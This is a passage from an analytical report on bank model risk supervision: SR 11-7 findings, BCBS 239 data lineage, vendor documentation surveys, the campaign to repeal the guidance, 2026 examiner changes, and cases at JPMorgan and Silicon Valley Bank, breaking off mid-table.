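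The topic is also broader than its label. For all but the very largest banks, the economists compared their topics with the categories that Federal Reserve staff used. About 29% of the modelling topic came from findings that staff had filed under market and liquidity risk, 16% from credit risk and 14% from anti-money-laundering rules. The economists also applied the five topics to investment analysts' questions on banks' earnings calls, and classified about 32% of that material as risk modelling. Few of those analysts are likely to have been asking about validation. Much of the material was probably included because it contained words like "risk" and "loss", even though it had little to do with any particular model.

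### Slow to close, seldom punished

Only 9% of new findings concerned risk modelling, but these were heavily concentrated in the 32 holding companies that took part in the Federal Reserve's stress tests at some point. In these tests, a bank estimates how much it would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital. The table gives the study's averages per bank.

| Type of bank | New findings per quarter | New modelling findings per quarter | Open findings | Open modelling findings |
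|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress-tested holding companies | 6.0 | 2.8 | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| State-chartered member banks | 1.4 | 0.07 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| Other holding companies | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The number of findings seems to have depended a lot on how closely examiners looked. Holding companies with assets just under $50 billion received about one new finding a quarter, and those just over it received about four. The $50 billion mark was roughly the threshold for the stress tests, and size made little difference among banks on the same side of it. Banks with poor supervisory ratings received more findings on every topic except modelling.

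The modelling findings are hard to connect to the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve ran the first of its annual stress tests in early 2011 and issued the guidance that April, so both could have led examiners to write more about models. The data also stop at the end of 2014, when the guidance was less than four years old.

Modelling findings took about 500 days to close on average, against fewer than 270 for compliance findings. After Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues adjusted for differences between banks, compliance findings still closed in roughly half the time. Capital and liquidity findings, however, closed only about 9% faster than modelling findings, so modelling findings were not uniquely slow to close. The 500-day average leaves out findings still open when the data ended, so the true figure is probably higher. Stress-tested banks were receiving 2.8 modelling findings a quarter and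 closing 2.0, so their backlog was growing.

Few penalties seem to have followed findings about modelling. The Federal Reserve rates banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). When a bank's open findings about its loans rose by one over a year, its rating worsened by 0.035 on average. The estimate was similar for findings about capital and liquidity, but close to zero for those about modelling. This is partly to be expected, since the ratings depend heavily on capital and loan quality.

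The economists also found no significant link between modelling findings and formal actions, which are public orders with legal force. But the modelling estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for capital and liquidity findings, where each additional finding was associated with a 0.8 percentage point higher chance of a formal action.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offered two explanations. Banks may have dealt with modelling findings promptly, so examiners did not need to go further, or supervisors may have considered these findings less urgent or important. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the 500-day figure.

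Another possibility is that the problems were hard to solve. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* (August 2013) acknowledged that banks had few real outcomes against which to check a stress-test model, because severe downturns are rare. A bank has to address that by finding older data, building a second model for comparison or testing how much the results change when the assumptions change, rather than by writing a better report.

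Banks should have been able to close clerical findings, such as a demand to add a section on proxies to a file, within weeks. The long delays are therefore some evidence that most modelling findings required more substantive work. But a bank with 34 open findings might also leave the clerical ones until last because delaying them has few consequences. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that banks with more open findings took longer to close new ones, which is consistent with a shortage of staff, although they could not establish the cause. The inspector general's 2026 report suggests that examiners may also have caused some of the delay.

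In Liberty Street Economics, the same economists wrote that modelling findings rest to some extent on "soft" information, which depends more on an examiner's judgement than on figures an outsider could check. A reader of the statistics cannot tell whether a finding reflects a sound judgement about a weak model or a minor objection to a template.

### Stress tests had their own penalty

The Federal Reserve could also penalize a holding company for weak models without downgrading it or taking formal action. Under a 2011 regulation, holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets had to submit an annual capital plan that included their intended dividends and share buybacks. If the Federal Reserve objected to the plan, the company could not make any payouts without written permission. The Federal Reserve could object because the company had too little capital or because its methods and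 controls were poor.

The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2013* lists the decisions on 18 companies. Fourteen passed without conditions. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase passed on condition that they repaired weaknesses immediately and submitted new plans by the end of September. Ally Financial failed on both capital and process.

BB&T failed only because of its process, and it could not carry out its planned payouts. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario, its common equity fell to 7.76% of risk-weighted assets, which was above the required 5% and higher than the figures for Bank of America (6.04%) and JPMorgan Chase (5.56%). This suggests that modelling and control problems sometimes had consequences, at least for the largest banks.

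The published reasons do not mention documentation. The Federal Reserve wrote only that the companies it objected to had capital-planning deficiencies serious enough to undermine their stress-test results, the reliability of the whole process, or both. In March 2013 BB&T had disclosed that it was correcting how it calculated risk-weighted assets, which lowered its capital ratios, and the 7.76% does not reflect the correction. The Federal Reserve did not link this to the objection. An outsider cannot tell whether BB&T lost its payouts because of a bad model, a missing record or something else.

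The August 2013 paper on capital planning has much more detail. The Federal Reserve wrote it to set out its expectations and describe the range of practice it had seen, without naming banks. But the short section on documentation contains only expectations, with nothing on how well banks met them. The Federal Reserve expected documents to be detailed, describe what the bank really does, allow for "review and challenge" and give decision-makers relevant information.

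The findings on model inventories are more useful. In 2013, banks with weak practices could not identify all the models they used for capital planning. They also left some models unreviewed, including some stress-testing models with a large effect on the results, and lacked independent validators who could criticise the models. Regulators had asked for a list of models in the 2011 guidance, more than two years earlier. These banks were among the largest in the country, and they could not have documented models they did not know they were using.

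Other banks kept their inventories up to date and were open about which models had not passed validation. They restricted the use of those models or checked them against an alternative. At these banks, the record of a model's status changed how the bank used the model.

Board minutes varied in the same way. According to the Federal Reserve, the better banks' minutes explained how the board had reached its decisions and what information it had used, and some included evidence that directors had challenged the results. Other banks' minutes were "very brief and opaque", and some banks did not formally record key decisions at all. In some cases senior managers who had reviewed the weaknesses in their process recommended more cautious plans, such as smaller payouts.

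The Federal Reserve also reported that some banks had produced parts of their forecasts with methods that were "not robust, transparent, and/or repeatable". That wording covers at least three different faults. A forecast that nobody can repeat fails the test of whether a competent stranger could reconstruct the work, but one that is not robust might still be very well documented. The Federal Reserve found that capital planning staff at some banks had drawn up their own risk inventories with no connection to the bank-wide inventory, so the banks had no assurance that the two agreed.

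All 18 companies had difficulties in at least one of the areas where the Federal Reserve saw room for improvement, but the paper gives no counts for any particular weakness. The Federal Reserve also had an interest in showing that its stress tests found real problems. Still, examiners are unlikely to have invented a failing as concrete as "could not identify all its models".

In a review that ended in 2021, the European Central Bank recorded thousands of deficiencies in large euro-area banks' internal models. Those banks need permission to use such models to calculate their capital requirements, so the review, like the US stress tests, provides evidence about binding rules but little about what guidance can achieve.

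### Data dictionaries and lineage

The closest parallel to dataset documentation in bank supervision is BCBS 239, a set of principles for risk data published in January 2013 by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, some financial companies had struggled to work out their total exposure to a risk, partly because the relevant data was in separate systems.

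Eleven of the principles are for banks and three are for supervisors. A bank should be able to produce accurate data on all its material risks, largely by automatic means, and quickly in a crisis. It should also be able to answer unusual requests, and should reconcile and validate its risk reports. The principles are aimed mainly at the world's most important banks, and some countries have not written them into their rules.

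None of this is possible if two parts of a bank use the same word for different things. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) therefore treats data dictionaries, which record what each item of data means, as a key part of the principle on accuracy. Suppose the bank with the default model also owns a credit card company. The bank counts a loan as defaulted when a payment is 90 days late, and the card company when it is 30 days late. Adding their default totals would produce a number with no clear meaning, but a shared dictionary would show beforehand that the definitions differ.

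Banks also need data lineage, which the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) defines as the traceability of data from origin to final use. In the default model, the number of missed payments starts at the credit bureau, passes through the bank's extract program into the loan file, and then into the model and the loss estimate the board sees. A risk manager who thought suspiciously few borrowers had missed payments could follow the lineage backwards and discover that the extract program had turned blanks into zeros.

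A dictionary and a lineage record would answer many of a datasheet's questions about what the data mean, where they came from and what was done to them, but neither has to include a warning about unsuitable uses. BCBS 239 is also mainly about the data in risk reports, so an old loan file used to build a model might fall outside a bank's programme. In 2023 the Basel Committee recommended that banks specify which reports, models and indicators their programmes cover.

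### Two fully compliant banks out of 31

Supervisors rate each bank from 1 to 4 on each of the eleven principles. A 4 means full compliance and a 3 means only minor work remains. The first group of banks had until January 2016 to comply. Three banks scored 4 on every principle in 2017, but none of 34 did in 2019. The latest count, from the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), is two fully compliant banks out of 31 as of June 2022.

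This measure is demanding because a single 3 disqualifies a bank, and most banks scored 3 or 4 across the principles in 2022. But they had almost stopped improving. GARP, a professional association for risk managers, cites a calculation by the accounting firm PwC that the average score rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. The scores for timely data and accurate reports fell.

Banks had expected to do far better. In the 2019 assessment, 23 of the 34 banks were due to comply fully by the end of 2020.

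The ratings also depend on how closely supervisors examine the banks. The Basel Committee attributed the drop from three compliant banks to none partly to deeper analysis and the wider scope of banks' own projects. In its 2023 report, it gave similar reasons for some later changes and added that the pandemic had exposed weaknesses. A bank's score may therefore have fallen because its earlier score was too generous, rather than because its data got worse.

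The 2022 assessment covered eight US banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. The committee does not publish individual results, but only two banks worldwide were fully compliant, so at least six of these eight were not.

The 2023 report describes banks that considered themselves "fully compliant", some for several rounds of assessment, while they were running multi-year programmes to fix systemic problems with data quality. According to the Basel Committee, most of these banks read the principles narrowly. They may have been sincere, because a bank can have good data in its main risk reports and poor data everywhere else. Even so, this is the best evidence in any of these records that a bank can judge itself compliant on paper while its working data remain poor. The committee does not say how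 many banks this describes.

Examiners' records support both common explanations for thin dataset documentation. Banks' programmes were often underfunded and received too little attention from directors and senior managers, which is the labour problem on a large scale. Old, incompatible systems and manual workarounds caused much of the remaining trouble, which looks more like the integration problem. The failings the committee listed in 2020 included heavy reliance on manual steps that nobody had properly documented. Several banks still lacked complete data lineage in 2022.

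Some banks had linked bonuses and pay to goals for risk data, which the Basel Committee described as an example of good governance. The 2011 guidance contains nothing this specific about rewarding documentation. The committee did not report whether the bonuses improved the data.

In a "fire drill", supervisors ask a bank for unusual figures at short notice to see whether it can produce them. The pandemic served as an unplanned drill, and some banks had to assemble reports by hand. A drill shows whether staff can find and combine the data, which a review of policies and data dictionaries may not reveal. The equivalent for model documentation would be to ask a statistician from another department to refit the default model using the file.

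Supervisors were more reluctant to use penalties. They mostly sent follow-up letters or required independent reviews, and very rarely restricted a bank's payouts or business. The Basel Committee urged them to consider stronger measures against banks with long-standing problems. Banks might have moved faster under such pressure, as they may have done in the US stress tests, but nobody has shown that this would have improved their data rather than their presentations to supervisors.

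The anonymous case studies in the Basel Committee's 2023 report contain a few signs that people used the records. One bank named owners for its data, so anyone unsure what an item meant knew whom to ask. Another wrote down the limitations of its data and reviewed them at monthly meetings. A third inventoried its large data stores, found some of the contents duplicated or unused, and consolidated them. Supervisors chose these examples to illustrate good practice, so the examples show that such uses exist but not how common they are.

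The Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter gives no new count. It says lineage is still difficult because old systems persist, data are scattered, and the lineage itself keeps changing and is expensive to maintain. The Committee suggests that demonstrating savings and efficiency can help secure money for automated tools. It seems that people who wanted to record where a bank's data came from still had to argue for funding thirteen years after the principles appeared.

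## What bank staff, trade groups and officials say

Examiners' records seldom show what happened inside a bank after staff finished documenting a model. Bank staff know more, such as whether a supplier ever answered questions about its data. But almost everyone who has spoken publicly about the 2011 guidance had a stake in it. Model risk managers owe part of their budgets and authority to it, and trade groups want their members to spend less on compliance.

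### The annual surveys

The Risk Management Association (RMA), a professional body that is now ProSight Financial Association, surveys banks' model risk managers each year. RMA (2024) reported answers from 100 senior risk leaders, most of them at North American banks ranging from small to very large. It gave no response rate and did not explain how respondents were chosen. People who volunteer to answer detailed questions about model risk probably take the subject more seriously than average.

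Banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people working on internal validation and wanted 18 more. Few banks are that large, so the averages may depend on a handful of answers. Most heads of department would like more staff, so the wish for 18 more is weak evidence of a shortage. The average of 115 suggests that these banks wanted more than files for examiners, which they could probably have produced with fewer people. Critics of the guidance would reply that a staff of this size is the bureaucracy they object to.

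RMA counted validators, but not the hours developers spend on documentation. Most developers worked in the business lines, while 85% of banks kept validation in an independent control group, up from 64% in 2022. The developer who documents a model therefore often works for the part of the bank that wants to use it.

More than 90% of respondents to RMA's survey said they formally reviewed their highest-risk models every year. Almost 90% had found issues through such reviews, although most said this happened less than half the time. About two-thirds had sometimes ordered a full validation as a result. These answers suggest that the reviews are more than a formality, but RMA did not distinguish substantive issues, such as a wrong loss estimate, from clerical ones, such as a missing signature.

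ProSight Financial Association's *ProSight's Model Risk Survey Highlights Core Principles, Challenges As Focus, Regulation Shift* (2026) comes closer to showing whether reviews change decisions. Forty percent of respondents said that if a review found a severe enough problem, their institution would stop using the model until it was fixed. This describes policy, and ProSight did not report how many banks had ever paused a model or how many respondents the survey had. ProSight ran the survey before April 2026, so the answers describe practice under the 2011 guidance.

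ProSight's Model Validation Consortium conducted the survey, and its director, Will Kutteh, concluded that institutions "need more manpower" as they use more models. An organisation devoted to validation has an interest in that conclusion. Answers that reflect badly on the respondents are more credible, and several concern outside suppliers.

### Suppliers that banks seldom leave

In 2024, 68% of RMA's respondents said vendors' documentation was lacking on data, inputs and parameter values, up from 43% in 2022. A rise that large would be very unlikely to happen by chance if each survey had drawn about 100 banks at random. But different banks may have answered, and they may have been buying different products, since 70% of respondents in 2024 used some form of AI or machine learning. Validators may also have become stricter about documentation that had not changed.

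In 2022, only 4% of respondents thought vendors described the opaque parts of their models very well. The figure was 3% in 2024, 1% in 2025 and 2% in 2026, when ProSight counted "very or extremely well" together. Vendors clearly explained little throughout, but it is less clear that they were getting worse, because banks' overall opinion of them was already so low in 2022 that it could hardly fall.

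When a vendor's documentation is inadequate, 84% of ProSight's respondents ask for more, and 10% accept the vendor's claim that the analytics are valid. Asking seems to achieve little, since RMA's respondents said in 2024 that approaching vendors directly rarely led to further insights.

| Response to a vendor's failings | Share of respondents, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Issue a validation finding | 54% |
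| Re-evaluate the model's risk rating | 49% |
| Monitor the model more often | 44% |
| Stop using the vendor | 14% |

Even the 14% may overstate how often banks end vendor relationships over such failings. When ProSight asked respondents how many they had ended for this reason in the past three years, 96% answered zero.

Banks seem to have very little leverage over these vendors. About nine in ten banks outsource some part of building, testing or running their models, and Kutteh described banks as "beholden to their providers" because building their own alternatives can cost too much. A vendor that expects banks to complain but not cancel has little commercial reason to write better documents or reveal methods that a competitor could copy.

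A bank's best chance to demand documentation is before it signs the contract, but many banks don't use it. In 2024, a third of respondents always or usually wrote model risk requirements into vendor contracts, while 55% did so less than half the time or never. The 96% figure leaves out vendors that banks rejected before signing. Model risk staff help choose vendors at about three-quarters of institutions, so they may have more influence at that stage than the cancellations suggest.

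When a supplier, such as the credit bureau in the hypothetical default model, will not explain its methods, the bank can check a sample of the data, monitor the model's errors more closely or restrict the model's use. About 65% of RMA's respondents used workarounds like these. Some are valuable, and restricting a model actually changes a decision. But the bank still cannot describe where one of the model's two inputs comes from, even if the rest of its documentation is thorough.

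Vendors might partly make up for poor documentation by having their models independently tested, but this is uncommon. Almost half of ProSight's respondents said that at most a tenth of their vendors supplied evidence of independent validation. The agencies addressed their 2011 advice on vendor models to the banks that use them, not to the vendors.

### The campaign for repeal

The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), a lobbying and research group for large banks, had been attacking bank supervision in general before it criticized the model guidance. BPI's *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024) described a crisis in examinations that was "unseen" because the process is secret. In April 2025, BPI called for the model guidance to be repealed, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*.

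BPI argues more broadly that examiners treated advice as law. Sarah Flowers, one of its lawyers, told a House subcommittee the same month that standards presented as "best practices" or "supervisory expectations" were as binding in practice as regulations. She also complained of matters requiring attention (MRAs) about routine subjects such as vendor management, and described "industry MRAs", which examiners send to several banks in almost identical terms (*Testimony of Sarah Flowers*, 2025).

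If Flowers is right, the guidance had real force, and examiners enforced it in a way that could easily produce compliance artifacts. A bank that receives the same demand as its competitors has good reason to find out what satisfied the examiner elsewhere and copy it. But MRAs are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how common identical demands were. BPI represents the banks that received them, so it has unusual knowledge of the demands but also a reason to choose the worst examples.

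By November 2025 BPI had support from some Republicans. Members of the House Financial Services Committee, including its chairman, wrote to the three agencies asking them to rescind the model guidance and three other documents. They noted that the agencies had never submitted the model guidance to Congress, but they argued mainly on policy grounds. They said examiners had stretched guidance meant for models of lending, capital and the like to cover every kind of model, and even tools that were not models. They said banks had built "multi-stage bureaucracies" as a result, and customers were paying for them. The letter gave no figures for these costs.

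Other trade groups asked for less. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) wanted the government to clarify how existing guidance applied to AI and to take a more "risk-based and innovation-centric approach". BPI also sometimes used milder language. In a letter to the White House science office, it called for the "modernization of legacy model risk frameworks", according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

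Banks' own model risk chiefs wanted to keep the guidance. Risk.net reported that senior model risk executives at US banks were "at odds" with BPI, and that practitioners wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. These executives work more closely with the models than BPI's lawyers or members of Congress do, but they also had a personal stake in keeping the guidance. A validator who wants to stop a profitable lending model is more persuasive when citing an instruction from the Federal Reserve than when giving a personal opinion. The executives could sincerely value that authority even though they knew that hardly anyone reads the files.

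Their position is therefore evidence that the guidance helped people inside banks to challenge models, but it is much weaker evidence about documentation. It would also be misleading to say that "banks" wanted repeal, since the staff who ran the programmes disagreed with the association that lobbied for their employers.

### Cost and usefulness

Evidence that banks spent a great deal on model documentation does not show whether they learned anything from it, because a document's cost does not determine its usefulness. The careful account of the invented loan file, for example, took days to write but exposed a $670,000 underestimate of losses.

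Most of the critics' figures are about cost, and they cover far more than models. In a letter to the agencies, the Bank Policy Institute (2025) cited its own survey, which found that compliance staffing had risen by 62% since 2016. The survey also found that in 2023 senior managers spent 42% of their time on compliance and boards spent 44%. It defined compliance as anything done to satisfy law, regulation, guidance or other government mandates, including those of securities and consumer regulators. The cost of the model guidance therefore can't be separated from the total.

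BPI's survey excluded ordinary risk management, such as loan underwriting. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but model validation is both ordinary risk management and compliance, because a bank tests its default model both to avoid bad loans and to satisfy its examiner. The cost of the guidance is only the cost of work the bank would otherwise have skipped, and a manager answering the survey can only guess how much that is.

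The House Republicans came closer to calling the work useless. They wrote that most models and other tools outside financial reporting and capital adequacy pose no material financial risk and should not concern examiners. This is mainly a complaint that banks were validating the wrong models, and it doesn't address whether thorough documentation of an important model is worth having. Their claim about risk also fits poorly with RMA's 2024 survey, in which banks rated about a third of their models high-risk and another third moderate. These were the banks' own ratings, though they came from risk managers, who may see danger more readily than lending managers do.

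The claim that all models got the same treatment has mixed support. Just over half of RMA's respondents validated moderate-risk models every three years and low-risk ones every five, and by 2026 nearly a third of institutions had no fixed timetable for validating their lowest-risk models. Banks evidently felt free to treat lower-risk models somewhat differently. But just over 80% formally reviewed even their moderate- and low-risk models every year, which supports the complaint about wasted effort.

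The complaint about non-models is harder to judge. The share of institutions that kept non-models within their model risk programme rose from 38% in 2025 to 60% in 2026, according to ProSight. If examiners' pressure were the only reason, one might expect the share to have fallen when the Federal Reserve began telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Banks may have found it convenient to manage models and non-models together, or may have been slow to react. Different banks may also have answered the survey each year.

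BPI has also objected to the burden of another data rule, even though the records it requires have a clear use. The FDIC requires some banks to keep records from which it can quickly work out how much of each deposit is insured if the bank fails. BPI complained to the agencies that the FDIC was pursuing "perfect datasets". When customers did not supply missing information, a bank that wanted relief had to contact them at least three times before certifying that it complied, and then once a year.

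A chief executive or chief operating officer has to sign the certificate, and BPI warned that any known discrepancy could make signing harder. These executives therefore face the same deterrent to candour as a developer writing down an error in a loan file. BPI wanted the FDIC to concentrate on material errors and eventually drop the certificate. These changes might save money without making the records less useful, and might make banks more willing to look for gaps.

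### New instructions to examiners

Inside the Federal Reserve, documentation lost priority several months before the agencies replaced the guidance. On 29 October 2025, Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to give "excessive attention" to paperwork or procedures where the bank's soundness was not materially at risk. The memo implemented the priorities of Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, which Aiken and Williams called "a significant shift" from past practice.

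The memo's wording allows examiners to criticize bad documentation where it matters. But Aiken and Williams offered no evidence that examiners had been giving documentation too much attention, or that the documents were useless. The memo is a management decision, and it shows what senior officials wanted examiners to do next.

Supporters of the change often cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest US banks, points out that supervisors had raised 31 issues with the bank before it collapsed. Twenty concerned governance and controls, including data governance and vendor management, and relatively few concerned the capital and liquidity problems that brought it down. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress there had been "a lot of focus on process" and too little on basic banking risks. His remark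 is more credible than a lobbyist's would be because he was criticising his own institution.

The count of 31 is weaker evidence than it looks. By the Forum's own account, supervisors identified the bank's poor management of liquidity risk but then failed to act decisively. Fewer findings about data governance might have freed supervisors to act sooner, but they might have hesitated anyway.

Aiken and Williams also changed how examiners decide whether a bank has corrected a problem. They told examiners to rely on the bank's internal auditors instead of repeating their checks, unless the auditors were rated unsatisfactory. Guynn and Williams softened this in April 2026. Examiners should now assess the auditors' work before relying on it, and can do their own checks if the auditors are ineffective or have not reviewed the correction.

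The effect on documentation could be large. Suppose examiners had told the bank to explain the missing payment histories in its loan file. Under the new approach, an examiner may read an internal auditor's conclusion that the explanation is adequate without reading the explanation itself. Michael Power worried about auditors who inspect systems of control rather than the work. His worry has some force here, although a good internal auditor may know the loan data better than a visiting examiner.

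The April update also gives two examples of losses that would clearly count as significant harm and so could justify an MRA: a loss that leaves the bank below the "well capitalized" level, and one that causes a large outflow of cash in a short time. The $670,000 error in the loan file would be far too small to do either at a bank of any size. Guynn and Williams do not say that only losses of this kind count, but an examiner with a complaint about one model's data now has a lot to prove.

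Another provision may encourage honest documentation. If a bank finds a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners should normally treat it as a non-binding observation instead of an MRA. A developer who writes that the extract program turned blanks into zeros is then less likely to bring an MRA on the bank. This only helps if developers hear about the policy and the bank's managers are equally forgiving.

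Both memos discourage reviews that compare several banks at once, which now need approval from a senior official. Flowers noted in her testimony that Bowman had argued such reviews lead examiners to "grade on a curve" and penalise variety. That is a fair concern about templates, but much of what outsiders know about good and bad model records comes from comparisons across banks, including the Federal Reserve's 2013 account of stress-test models. Having fewer comparisons will make it harder to tell whether the new policy has made records better or worse.

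Public criticism has mostly focused on new technology. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap the policies that raised the threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. An opposition politician has reasons to attack the administration's regulators, so the objection needs support from other sources.

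Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools they can use to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though the federal agencies stopped short of writing rules. Former officials may overrate the methods they used, but they no longer have to defend an agency's current policy. Harker's argument is about AI and does not directly defend the documentation standard that the agencies dropped in April.

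### Reactions since April 2026

The agencies presented the new guidance as relief. The OCC (2026) connected it to an effort to reduce "unnecessary burden" and base examinations more on risk. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reported that Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the change. He said the old guidance predated generative AI, created uncertainty and had hurt banks' ability to innovate. This is a third kind of complaint, about products that banks held back, and it is not evidence about the quality of the files on existing models.

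Model risk managers were less comfortable. "Everybody is in a state of mass confusion," one model risk executive told Risk.net in *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*. The same article reported that banks welcomed the chance to prioritise their model reviews but worried about AI and future changes of policy. The executive's remark suggests that some banks had organised their work around the text of the guidance and were unsure what to do without it, since a bank that documented models purely for its own benefit would have had less reason to be confused. But one person's remark soon after a surprise cannot represent the whole industry.

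Banks may keep much of their old documentation because they worry about future policy. A bank that discards its records in 2026 could face a stricter supervisor in 2029 and have to rebuild them from memory. Keeping a template, even an unpopular one, is much less work.

Advisers have not told banks to write less. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, told executives that management has more discretion under the new text but is expected to be able to defend its choices, such as which quantitative methods count as models. Orman, in the trade magazine Bank Director, recommended that banks carefully document how they classify their anti-money-laundering systems. A bank could end up documenting why a tool is not a model instead of how the tool works. Consultancies earn money from such work, so their advice is a poor guide to how much of it banks are doing.

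State regulators have meanwhile moved towards more detailed requests, at least for AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the regulators' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many small banks could face a new list of documents for their AI systems soon after federal agencies shortened the list for ordinary models.

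The federal agencies' decision to leave generative AI out of the April guidance drew the sharpest comment. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) objected that regulators had "carved AI out" just as banks were building it into lending and trading. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) said bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI agents themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* was more sympathetic, arguing that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework and that the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models as well as the risk of using bad ones.

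ProSight's survey suggests how the exclusion could affect validation. Among institutions that classify AI systems as models, 87% validate them at least sometimes, while 60% of those that classify them as non-model tools never validate them. Of all respondents, 42% said they never validate AI systems that they list in a separate AI inventory, and 38% said they do so only sometimes.

These figures are among the better signs that the 2011 regime led banks to do real work, because a system that counted as a model was much more likely to be checked. The label may not be the whole cause, since banks probably classify as models the systems that are easiest to test, such as a machine-learning version of the default formula, and put chatbots elsewhere. The figures also show that a bank can list a system without ever examining it, in which case a manager could learn from the inventory that the bank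 owns the system, but not whether it works.

Banks had begun separating AI from their other models before the agencies did. A ProSight survey completed before the April change found that the share of institutions with a separate AI inventory rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. But in its November framework for examiners, the OCC advised against treating AI, which it now calls super intelligence, as a separate category of risk, Newsroom America reported.

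## Case reports of models and data that went wrong

Surveys and lobbying letters record what people chose to report. Investigators can learn more because they read the emails, spreadsheets and review notes from the weeks when a bank decided to trust a model. This section applies the five tests of a useful document to four cases: a trading loss at JPMorgan Chase, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve's own stress-test models, and Citigroup's data.

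### A spreadsheet at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 it lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank limited the office's risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If one-day VaR at the 95% level is $100 million, the bank should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

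In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit. At the end of the month the bank's Model Review Group approved a new VaR model, and the office's reported VaR fell by about half while its traders were adding to their positions.

A management task force and a board committee at JPMorgan Chase each investigated. The bank announced their findings in its *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the securities regulator, and conceded there that regulators might see the facts differently. Two months later, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a longer and harsher account, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

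According to the task force, the reviewers saw before they approved the model that its calculation required someone to copy and paste data between a series of spreadsheets. They called this "error prone" and made automation part of an action plan, but nobody checked whether the automation took place. They also accepted limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with actual gains and losses, after the modeller told them that the office lacked the data for more.

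The reviewers were under pressure to finish. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes a 23 January email in which a trader told the modeller to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result.

After the losses, the task force discovered that one of the spreadsheets also contained a mistake. To measure volatility, meaning how much a rate moves around, the modeller intended to divide each change in the rate by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided by their sum, which, as the anonymous case collection Forensic Legibility notes, halved the volatility. Suppose a rate moves from 4 to 6:

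intended: (6 − 4) / ((6 + 4) / 2) = 2 / 5 = 0.40

actual: (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 2 / 10 = 0.20

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its proper size, and so did the volatility calculated from those changes. If losses rise in proportion to volatility and nothing else differs, a true VaR of $130 million would appear as $65 million. For the real model, the task force could not say how far the error had lowered VaR, partly because it might not have affected every instrument, and the bank had expected the new method to give lower figures anyway.

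Reading the model's description would probably not have exposed the mistake, since the description presumably gave the formula the modeller intended. Someone who rebuilt the calculation from that description and compared the results with the model's would have had a good chance of finding it. The outsider standard in the 2011 guidance does not require such a rebuild.

According to Forensic Legibility, the deeper fault was that the office could propose changes to the measure that determined whether it was within its limit. The argument is persuasive, even though its author is unknown. Reviewers could approve the new method as defensible without asking why the office wanted it that month.

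The Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan had told the OCC about the breached limit and the upcoming model change, and that the OCC pursued neither at the time. The episode is weak evidence about how banks and examiners behaved once they were used to the 2011 guidance, which was then nine months old.

The board committee's recommendations mostly concerned authority. The committee wanted directors to make clear what stature and independence they expected risk staff to have, and to receive more systematic reports on model approval. It also wanted the board's risk committee to have a say in hiring and firing the chief risk officer. None of the recommendations JPMorgan listed in its filing called for longer model documentation.

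### An assumption about deposits at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of how it had supervised the bank. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review.

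According to the review, the bank had breached its internal limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed an assumption in its model so that depositors would appear to keep their money in the bank for longer. The measured risk fell, although the bank had neither sold bonds nor bought protection.

For example, a hypothetical bank has $100 billion of loans and bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. Its assets have a duration of four years, meaning they lose roughly 4% of their value for each percentage point rise in interest rates. If rates rise by two points, the assets lose $8 billion. The deposits offset part of this loss because cheap funding is worth more when market rates are high. The offset is larger if the bank expects depositors to stay longer.

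| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Offset from deposits | Fall in value of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $8.0 billion | $3.6 billion | 44% |
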